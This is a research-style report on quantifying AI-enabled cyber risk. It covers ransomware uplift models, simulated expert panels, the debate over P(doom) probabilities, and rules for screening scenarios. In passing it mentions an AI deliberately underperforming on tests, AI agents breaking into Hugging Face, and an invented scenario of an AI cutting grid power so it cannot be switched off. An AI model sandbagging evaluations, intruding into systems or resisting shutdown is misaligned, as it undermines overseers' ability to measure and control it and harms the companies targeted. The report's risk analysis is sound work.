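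0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064, or 6.4%

Recovering from a successful attack costs a firm about $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 to the average cost. The team rounded the sum to $0.8 million:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

As a check, they scaled the groups' ransom income up to the roughly 3,000 people they thought were in the business. This gave $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. The comparison supports the rough size of the model's ransom payments, but these make up only a fifth of the damage it estimates.

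On closer inspection, the attack records support the model less well. The model implies that each group succeeds about 13 times a year, while the records show roughly three to six victims a year per affiliate. The report uses "affiliate" to mean a whole group when counting attackers, but one person when estimating attempts. If the records give victims per group, the model's figure is too high by a factor of two to four. If they give victims per person, a group of ten should have 30 to 60 successes a year, and the model's figure is too low by a factor of roughly two to five.

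### A test of the reviewer

An outside expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, rewrote the explanations to match, and sent the model to one of their reviewers. He objected to all three false estimates, and the team concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

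One reviewer is very little evidence for that conclusion, and the team had warned him that some values might be false. The changes were also large, and one cut the chance of gathering data from 90% to 25%. The published log contains only his comments on the three false estimates, so readers cannot tell whether he objected to genuine ones too.

His other two objections were to numbers he called "a little high". The team had raised the chance of running the software from 50% to 85%, and the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%. Together, those changes would have raised the chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to 14%. Errors that look small at each stage can more than double the total, and a reviewer who had not been warned might have accepted them.

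### Linking test tasks to real attacks

There is little direct data on how much AI improves an attacker's chances, so the team relied on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. They considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. It has no built-in measure of difficulty, so the team used an AI model to rank its tasks and asked an expert to check part of the ranking.

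They assigned one benchmark to each factor or stage, then asked experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one, but usually fails at harder ones. For each stage, the experts estimated how likely attackers with full access to that model would be to get through it. For the other factors, the experts estimated a number of groups, a number of attempts or an amount of damage.

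Repeating the question for harder and harder tasks produces a table that converts test results into risk. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can look up its results in the table and recalculate the damage without bringing the experts back. This is the method's main attraction, because AI models change much faster than anyone can organise expert panels.

The accuracy of the conversion depends on how closely the benchmark tasks relate to the crime, and the connection is often weak. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people. They linked ransom payments to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, but noted that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. The largest uplift was in invoice fraud by email, which depends heavily on deception. The estimates for it drew on general knowledge that AI can write personalised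 emails and research victims, abilities that neither benchmark measures.

Real AI models also don't solve tasks in neat order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench that the team knew of had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. To fit this result into their table, they added the ranks:

3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

They then counted up from the easiest task until the next rank would have taken the sum past 113:

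1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

The model therefore treats this system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones. Under the same rule, a system that solved only the hardest task would count as able to solve the nine easiest. The team acknowledged that the procedure was imperfect, but every result that depends on BountyBench uses it to define "current AI".

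### How much damage AI added

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small firms. Each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. This process takes weeks or months for a single scenario, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, such as malware analyst and network defence specialist, and combined the answers. They also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm scenario so that the results could be compared with the human panel's.

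The simulated experts' most likely values for small-firm ransomware were:

| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

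The last row is the product of the factors, calculated in the same simple way as the baseline. The higher chance of success accounts for almost 60% of the increase with the AI of October 2025, and the additional groups account for about 20%. Because the factors multiply, each share is based on the logarithm of that factor's growth. The most important factor varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts.

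The simple products don't show how uncertain the estimates are. When the team ran a Monte Carlo simulation using the simulated experts' full ranges, the damage with the AI of October 2025 had a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. The most likely total was $103 million, well below the $260 million in the table, because most combinations of the uncertain factors give modest totals and a few give very large ones. For AI that solves every task, the most likely total was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

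Across the other scenarios, estimated damage was generally much higher with AI that solves every task than with the AI of October 2025. For sabotage of a major power company, the simulated experts thought that the October 2025 AI could not help much with the hardest technical steps, but that a model able to solve every task probably could. Risk could therefore rise suddenly even if test scores rise gradually.

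### Why AI seemed to reduce two risks

Estimated damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but they may partly have been repeating their prompt. The version published in the methodology paper included an instruction to allow for "real-world friction", such as AI errors that people must find and fix.

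Murray and colleagues identified a second cause, which has nothing to do with AI's usefulness. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline for some factor has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40. The formula the team used for quantities gives an average of

(1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5

If a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference and repeats the most likely value of 10, but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average becomes

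(5 + 4 × 10 + 15) / 6 = 10

The factor appears to fall by a quarter even though the expert's best guess has not changed. The same effect could have reduced the uplift in the other seven scenarios, where larger increases would have hidden it.

### Human and simulated experts

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, such as the chance of getting in. Part of the reason is that a probability cannot rise above 100%, while the number of criminals has no obvious upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the test tasks got harder. Some experts thought a very capable AI would attract many new criminals, while others pointed out that newcomers would still need a reputation and the trust of the gangs that supply the ransomware.

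The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, two estimates that are each 70% lower make the total about one-eleventh as large. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in damage was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

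Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but they were five versions of the same AI model. The published prompt also included a statement that they had been overconfident in the past, and the description of the network-defence specialist included an instruction to estimate attackers' abilities conservatively. Either could have lowered the totals. The simulated experts also sometimes contradicted themselves, estimating less uplift from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the question specified that it could solve all the easier ones as well.

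The human answers also had oddities. One expert gave an estimate for a factor with AI that was a third of the baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team had invited 43 people, but the panel had only nine, so one careless answer can noticeably change an average.

The comparison covers only one scenario. The close match on probabilities is a reason to keep testing simulated experts, particularly as AI models improve at forecasting. But the uplift figures for the other eight scenarios come entirely from simulated experts, and a tenfold error in any of them would be hard to notice.

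### What the models leave out

The models include only the routes that the team listed. Bayesian networks can include a "leak", which is a probability that the attack succeeds in some way nobody has described. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If the listed route has a 6.4% chance of success and unlisted routes have a 2% chance, the total is

1 − (0.936 × 0.98) = 0.083, or 8.3%

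That would add almost a third to the expected damage.

The study also leaves out whole scenarios. The team's experts had suggested that AI might lead to new kinds of attack, including attacks by AI agents themselves, but the team mostly kept to familiar crimes, arguing that new kinds would be a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Within those twelve months, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That attack fits none of the nine scenarios because no human criminal was behind it.

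The models also treat the factors as largely independent, with one exception. Each round of the simulation took all its values from the same expert, so an expert who was pessimistic about everything produced very high totals that averaging across experts would have hidden. But all nine models could be wrong for the same reason. If testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities, or the AI deliberately performs badly, its scores will be too low and every scenario will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this would matter more than any other number in the models.

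Another gap is rare, very expensive attacks, because the experts gave a range for the average damage, not for the worst case. If one successful attack in 1,000 spread from a small firm to its customers and cost $1 billion, it would add $1 million to the average damage per successful attack, more than doubling the $0.8 million in the ransomware model. The team recommended modelling such extreme losses separately.

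Some omissions make the estimates too high instead. The risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve. If a developer's safeguards kept half of the ransomware groups from using an AI model, the uplift would be roughly half as large. Anyone deciding whether to release an AI model would need to account for its safeguards, and Murray and colleagues suggested doing so by multiplying the estimate by the probability that attackers get full access.

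They advised against using the exact numbers for decisions, but thought relative results, such as which risks to tackle first, could still be useful. That seems reasonable within the ransomware model, where the human panel provides some check. Comparisons between scenarios need more caution, because the problem with narrow ranges affects some scenarios more than others.

### The estimates a year later

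As of December 2026, the results for "current AI" are more than a year out of date. They were probably too low even at the time, since nobody had published BountyBench scores for the newest models. AI has improved so much since then that the estimates for AI that solves every task probably describe today's AI better.

The table also ends with those estimates, so AI models that can solve every task all get the same risk estimate, even if one is much better at real attacks. The methodology paper requires benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, so such a table needs harder tests every few years, or possibly every few months. Each new test requires another round of expert estimates.

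Total cybercrime losses are too broad a measure to check the models against. Going by the simple products, the AI of October 2025 would add about $160 million a year to ransomware damage at small firms, less than 1% of the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that Americans reported for 2025. Ransomware figures also vary greatly for reasons unrelated to AI. In one industry survey, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025.

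Narrower predictions would be easier to test. Murray and colleagues predicted that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice. But the simulated experts expected an increase only from 200 attempts a year to about 250, which could easily be missed in such uneven data. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI models, criminals' habits and companies' defences are all changing at the same time. A better test would be to run a controlled experiment, in which some people attempt a stage of an attack with AI and others without it, and publish a prediction of the results beforehand. The team said they hoped to do this.

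SaferAI's researchers have since said that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main weakness of their approach. They are adding other evidence, including tests on realistic simulated networks, records of how people use AI models, and reports of real incidents. For loss of control, they have chosen a very different, more qualitative method.

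## Whether AI risks can be given probabilities at all

SaferAI's choice of a qualitative method for loss of control raises a doubt about the numerical methods in general. If probability is a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick defined it, anyone can give any event a probability. The dispute is about whether such a number deserves any weight when nothing similar has happened before. The answer depends partly on what the forecaster doesn't know.

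### Four kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might give a harmful answer to the same question three times in a thousand. With more tests, testers could measure that rate more precisely, but they still could not predict the next answer. Uncertainty about whether a model has a dangerous ability that testers failed to bring out is epistemic, because the model either has the ability or doesn't, and better tests could settle the matter.

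People can also know what might happen without being able to measure the odds. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and called the rest "uncertainty". Champagne makers, for example, lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no set of similar cases to count. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, because no case is completely unique. He also observed that business people estimate the odds anyway and then judge how far to trust their estimate.

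Under deep uncertainty, analysts may not even have a list of possible events. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a web page from the American research organisation RAND, applies the term when experts or those affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. All three problems can apply to a single AI scenario. For instance, testers may measure how often a model keeps up a deception but not know when it would start one outside the laboratory or how society would respond.

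### A die with three hidden sides

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You are about to roll the die, and someone asks you about the star.

- *How likely is it?* One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might say 1/3.
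- *How confident are you that it will come up?* You know of only one star among six sides, so your evidence supports 1/6.
- *Could it come up?* Only two sides are certainly blank, so as many as 4/6 could have stars.

The 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If you instead gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star, you would get 1/6 + (3/6 × 1/2) = 5/12, or 42%. Nothing you know about the die favours either answer. The bounds of 1/6 and 4/6 need no such assumption, but they are far apart. An expert who answers only "how likely" has already made some assumption to choose a number between the bounds, and the listener can't tell what it was.

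### The case against a number

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made the best-known case against using such numbers in government, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on probabilities of human extinction. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and they don't think a forecaster's guess is one. They accept forecasting as research, and they think forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's economic effects, can be useful.

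The case against giving AI risks probabilities starts with the lack of a track record. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Theory can sometimes make up for missing experience. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

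This seems right about extinction, but many scenarios that concern regulators are closer to car insurance. Banks know how often fraud succeeds, and a trial can measure how much AI helps a novice with one step of a task. Assigning a probability is hardest where the whole estimate depends on steps without data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that nobody can show a risk model is accurate without comparing it with real outcomes, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes.

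Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's general record can help. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. On a mixture of likely and unlikely events, the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. They conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration. But it takes that many forecasts because very unlikely events are a small part of the mixture, and an examiner could ask only about those. Suppose 500 independent events each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Probably none will happen. If the chance of each were really 1%, about five would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be only 0.7%. So a few hundred well-chosen questions could expose a hundredfold exaggeration about ordinary rare events, though not about AI catastrophe.

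Another part of the objection is that nobody can list all the events. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, which can help compare safeguards but cannot show that a system is safe. Troxell and colleagues add that people cannot yet say what some of the harms would be, and that insisting on numbers may then hide what is at stake. But a verbal assessment has the same gaps, and Troxell and colleagues still consider probability necessary, though not sufficient.

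Experts also disagree widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that the participants had little evidence to work with. At least some of the forecasts must be badly wrong. But the disagreement would have been just as large, and much harder to see, if everyone had written "unlikely" instead of giving a number.

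Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a single number is misleading, because experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which bewildered experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate this kind of estimate, known as "P(doom)", and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation.

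Even a clearly defined harm can have several probabilities. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the chance that one conversation with an AI system causes harm with the chance that at least one conversation does so during a year. If the chance per conversation is one in a million and people have ten million conversations a year, the chance for the year is over 99.99%.

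A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another ambiguity. If people would certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a catastrophic impact is close to zero, but that is no reason to stop preparing to deflect one. People who give a P(doom) estimate rarely say which precautions they assume. A carefully written question can fix both problems, but the evidence needed to answer it would still be missing.

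### Whether anyone can do without probabilities

One reply is that decisions imply odds anyway. Knight described an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person who has to bet on the next ball must act as if the chances were equal, even if three in four balls are red.

A regulator is often in a similar position. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. If only the expected loss matters, the safeguard is worth requiring when the probability of the disaster is above

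$50 million / $100 billion = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

A regulator who rejects the safeguard as too expensive has acted as if the probability were below 1 in 2,000, whether or not anyone wrote that down. Acting on a probability doesn't make it reliable, and the person at the urn still has no evidence that the colours are equally common. But the regulator only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 1 in 2,000, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Experts who put it at 1% and 10% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both figures are well above that threshold.

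The critics use rough odds too. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. Another reader objected that the risk could also be high, so the policies should work in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, whereas aviation regulators put it on the manufacturer, who has to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. Choosing between these principles is a political decision that better forecasts would not settle.

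Stating probabilities also helps people find the reasons for a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. According to Lohn, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

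Finally, people can correct a wrong number more easily than a vague word. The institute's biosecurity panel had given a higher risk estimate for the case in which AI matched expert virologists, so readers could switch to that estimate when this happened earlier than the panel had expected. If the panel had said "unlikely" for both estimates, the news might not have changed how readers saw the risk.

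### Intervals and bands

The simplest alternative to a single probability is a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an assessor who, instead of giving a model a 40% chance of providing inaccurate information, says the chance is 25% to 50%. The assessor considers the error at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip, and doesn't give a more exact figure.

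Suppose the $100 billion disaster has a probability between 0.01% and 1%. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $1 billion. A $5 million safeguard is worth buying anywhere in that range, while the $50 million safeguard may or may not be. A point estimate of 0.1% would make both look clearly worthwhile. With the interval, the regulator can see which decisions depend on better evidence.

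Intervals can also account for unknown common causes of failure. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and nobody knows how their failures are connected, the chance that all three fail together could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

But intervals soon become too wide to settle a decision, and someone then has to choose which end to use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* explains that using the upper end deliberately overestimates the risk, while using the lower end underestimates it to avoid unnecessary regulation. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious upper estimates, while rougher figures may be enough for choosing between safeguards. Two models can give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order.

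Bands are intervals with edges fixed in advance, often a factor of ten apart, like the likelihood levels that Wisakanto and colleagues use. An expert who can't choose between 0.2% and 0.7% can still choose "0.1% to 1%". But a risk can grow ninefold without leaving its band, and a tiny change near an edge can move it into another band. Multiplying bands also widens the range quickly. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the chain has a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

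Analysts with more evidence can show how confident they are in different parts of the range. Touzet and colleagues describe Paté-Cornell's five-level scale, which runs from naming only the worst case to drawing a family of risk curves. They recommend the higher levels for high-stakes decisions about AI.

### Possibility theory

In possibility theory, an analyst scores how far current knowledge rules an outcome out. The scores run from 0 (impossible) to 1 (nothing counts against it), and at least one outcome must score 1. For the damage from next year's worst AI incident, the scores might be:

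- under $1 billion: 1
- $1 billion to $10 billion: 0.6
- over $10 billion: 0.2

The possibility of a group of outcomes is the highest score in the group, so damage of at least $1 billion has a possibility of 0.6. The theory also defines necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite. Damage of at least $1 billion has a necessity of 1 − 1 = 0, because nothing the analyst knows requires it. Damage of no more than $10 billion has a necessity of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

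An analyst who knows nothing can give every outcome a score of 1. With probabilities, the analyst would have to divide 100% among the outcomes, and an equal split would look like evidence that they were equally likely.

A harm's possibility score is the highest score among the routes to it, and under the usual rule a chain is as possible as its least possible step. This prevents analysts from changing the answer just by listing more routes or steps. But extra independent routes do make a harm more likely, and taking the highest score would hide that. A regulator also can't multiply a possibility by a cost to get an expected loss.

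### Belief functions

Belief functions, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, keep the evidence for an event separate from the evidence against it. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That supports Mustard's guilt to a degree of 0.8, but the other 0.2 is not evidence of innocence, since an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three shares that add up to 1: [evidence for, evidence against, ignorance]. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. *Belief* is the share of evidence for the event, and *plausibility* is that share plus ignorance, which gives the 1/6 and 4/6 from before.

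A single probability can hide very different views. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could, in principle, have had equal evidence for catastrophe:

- sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]
- concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]

Lohn converts these to probabilities by leaving out ignorance and dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it, which gives the original 0.1% and 25%. Splitting ignorance evenly between the two sides would give about 25% and 50%, shrinking the gap from 250-fold to twofold. The groups' stated reasons suggest that their beliefs differed, but nobody asked the questions that would show by how much.

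Combining experts' judgments requires further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If each treats the rest as ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8) = 0.32. If the rest is instead confidence that there will be no catastrophe, their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the other shares, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

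| How the analyst treats the two answers | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is confidence in safety, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is confidence in safety, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |

These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, the analyst needs another method, closer to averaging.

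Dempster's rule can give absurd results. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that hackers caused an incident, another is 99% sure that an employee did, and both give the remaining 1% to a software fault. The rule makes the fault certain, because it is the only cause both investigators consider possible. Lohn acknowledges such paradoxes. He also acknowledges that experts may estimate belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, because they have had less practice. He recommends the method mainly as a clearer way to think and communicate.

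Its simplest use requires no formula. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Plausibility alone could mislead them because it is close to 100% for any danger that nobody has studied. A high value may be a reason to investigate, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend on protection.

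### Decision rules that need no probabilities

A regulator may be able to choose well without settling the odds. A robust policy is one that does acceptably in many possible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Suppose a new AI system will either prove safe or cause a disaster, and the costs, including lost benefits, are:

| Policy | AI proves safe | AI causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
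| Release at once | $0 | $200 billion |
| Release in stages | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| Delay | $30 billion | $30 billion |

One rule is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the extra cost compared with the best policy for the future that occurs. The largest regret is $170 billion for immediate release, $10 billion for staged release and $30 billion for delay, so this rule selects staged release. Staged release also has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of disaster is between about 3% and 71%, so experts can disagree widely within that range without affecting the decision. A group that estimates the probability at 0.1% would choose differently from one that estimates it at 25%, because 0.1% is below the range.

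Regulators who avoid probabilities still need judgment. A regulator who wants to minimize the worst possible loss would choose delay, because its worst possible loss is $30 billion, compared with $40 billion for staged release. Neither rule gives a reason to prefer it over the other.

Safety margins are another way to allow for ignorance, and nuclear regulators relied on them before they had usable probabilities. If a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80%, it can require safeguards at 60%. That protects against a moderate error in the estimate. But if one model scores 50% and the next scores 80%, the margin gives no advance warning. It also doesn't protect against dangers the test doesn't measure. Someone still has to decide how large an error to prepare for, and a wider margin costs more.

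All these rules depend on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst adds an extreme disaster that would cost $2 trillion after immediate release, $400 billion after staged release and $100 billion after delay, the largest regret for staged release rises to $300 billion. Delay then becomes the best choice, however unlikely the disaster is. Leaving the disaster out makes staged release the best choice again, but only by relying on a judgment that the disaster is too improbable to count.

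## Separating realistic scenarios from unrealistic ones

Analysts can't study everything that could go wrong, so they have to exclude some scenarios as too improbable. SaferAI's team began with 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and modelled nine. Screening means excluding scenarios by stated rules before the detailed analysis. These rules matter as much as the later estimates, because analysts rarely reconsider a scenario once they have excluded it.

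### Four grounds for dropping a scenario

A scenario may have no workable mechanism because at least one of its steps can't happen. For example, someone might worry that the supermarket's ordering assistant will empty the company's bank account. If the assistant can place orders but can't make payments, the analyst can drop the scenario without estimating anything. The exclusion no longer holds once someone lets the assistant make payments. It also has to rest on a fact that a colleague can check. "Nobody can see how the assistant would get into the account" is a much weaker reason, because there may be a way that nobody has thought of.

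Other scenarios are possible but too improbable to count as realistic. For example, the assistant might order far too much frozen food on the same night that a storm cuts the power to all 400 shops. If the two events are independent, the combination is extremely rare. But a storm warning might cause the assistant to stock up, so the analyst has to look for common causes before multiplying their probabilities.

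A scenario may also do too little harm. If a rounding error wastes $5 of herbs in one shop, nobody will call a meeting about it. If it happens in every shop every day, the yearly loss is

400 × 365 × $5 = $730,000

The analyst should therefore compare the limit with the yearly total, not with the cost of one mistake.

Finally, a scenario may be redundant when the list already includes a worse version of it, provided that the safeguards against the worse version also stop the milder one. A check that rejects orders above ten times the normal amount would stop an order for 25 times too much fruit but let through an order for three times too much. Smaller errors are also probably more common, so an analyst who drops them has to add their expected losses to the total.

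### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the mistake of judging the more detailed story more probable the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations that year. The second group's estimates were typically about three times as high, although every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion gave a reason for the break, and the forecasters seem to have judged how well the story held together.

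Screening scenarios by instinct favours well-written ones. "An AI system causes a blackout" sounds vague, but it is easier to picture an angry engineer giving an AI system the password to a power company's network, and the system cutting the power so that the company can't switch it off.

The remedy is to require a mechanism and a probability for each step, given the steps before it. With invented numbers, the chance that an angry engineer hands over the password in a given year might be 1 in 1,000. The system might then have a 1 in 20 chance of being able to control the grid from there, and a 1 in 50 chance of using that control to protect itself:

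1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1 in 1 million

Writing the steps down also shows which details are unnecessary. The system needs a password, but it doesn't matter whether the engineer was angry, careless or tricked. If the chance that the system gets a password by any means is 1 in 100, the scenario becomes ten times more likely, at 1 in 100,000. Carpenter and colleagues left open which details an underwriter should count. This example suggests counting a detail only if removing it would stop the mechanism from working or change the harm.

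Without that rule, a reviewer who wants to drop a scenario can keep asking for more steps until the product of their probabilities is tiny, which is the multiple-stage fallacy. Analysts should estimate the probability of the broadest version of a scenario before dropping it.

### A probability cut-off for nuclear waste

American rules for Yucca Mountain, a site in Nevada where the government planned to bury nuclear waste, contain an explicit numerical cut-off. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard, in eCFR's *Title 40*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, covers the Department of Energy's forecasts of how much radiation would escape. These forecasts "shall not include" events with less than one chance in 100 million of occurring per year. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, expresses the same limit over 10,000 years:

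10,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

The department must apply the cut-off. If it were optional, opponents could keep demanding studies of increasingly improbable events, and the department could choose which ones to study. Under the standard, the department may also leave out likelier events if doing so would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years.

The NRC's rules, in eCFR's *Title 10*, make the cut-off harder to abuse. The department must give a technical basis for including or excluding each event. It should not leave out an important factor merely because it is hard to quantify precisely. The cut-off applies to whole classes of events, such as all credible earthquakes at the site. Otherwise an analyst could split earthquakes by strength, depth and date until each was too rare to count.

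The NRC gave up on assigning a probability to one danger, that people might accidentally break into the repository many centuries from now. Neither history nor geology offers a way to estimate how likely that is, so the rules require the department to assume that an intrusion happens and to calculate how much radiation people would receive.

Nevada and others challenged the standards, and in 2004 a federal appeals court upheld everything except the decision to check compliance for only 10,000 years (Federal Register, 2009). The government then extended the period to up to a million years. Over that period, an event just below the yearly cut-off has about a 1 in 100 chance of happening, so the same cut-off can be strict or lenient depending on how long the danger lasts.

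The rules were still in force in the summer of 2026, although nobody has built the repository. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* reports that in February the NRC abandoned a repository security rule that had been pending since 2007.

An AI regulator could not sensibly copy the number. Geologists can estimate the chance of a volcanic eruption from rocks that record millions of years of eruptions, but nobody could defend putting an AI scenario's chance at 1 in 100 million a year rather than 1 in 1 million. The safeguards around the number would transfer much better because they don't require precise estimates. A regulator could still require developers to record their reasons, use broad classes, and assume an accident happens when its odds are unknowable.

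### From the worst case to credible evidence

American environmental law has a screening test that uses no number. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations for cases where an agency lacked important information and could not get it, or could get it only at an exorbitant cost. An agency that wanted to go ahead anyway had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

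Whatever worst case an agency described, someone could describe a worse one. In 1986 the US Council on Environmental Quality replaced its requirement that federal agencies analyze the worst case when they lacked information about a project's environmental effects. Agencies still had to consider catastrophic effects with a low probability, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not pure conjecture. They also had to state what information was missing and why it mattered.

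A federal appeals court in the western United States kept requiring worst case analyses, reasoning that court decisions had required them before the council did. One of its cases, about the possible effects of a proposed ski resort in Washington State on a herd of mule deer, reached the Supreme Court as *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a unanimous court that the Act does not require a worst case analysis. The court accepted the council's explanation that it had changed its rule because the old one drew too much attention to highly speculative harms.

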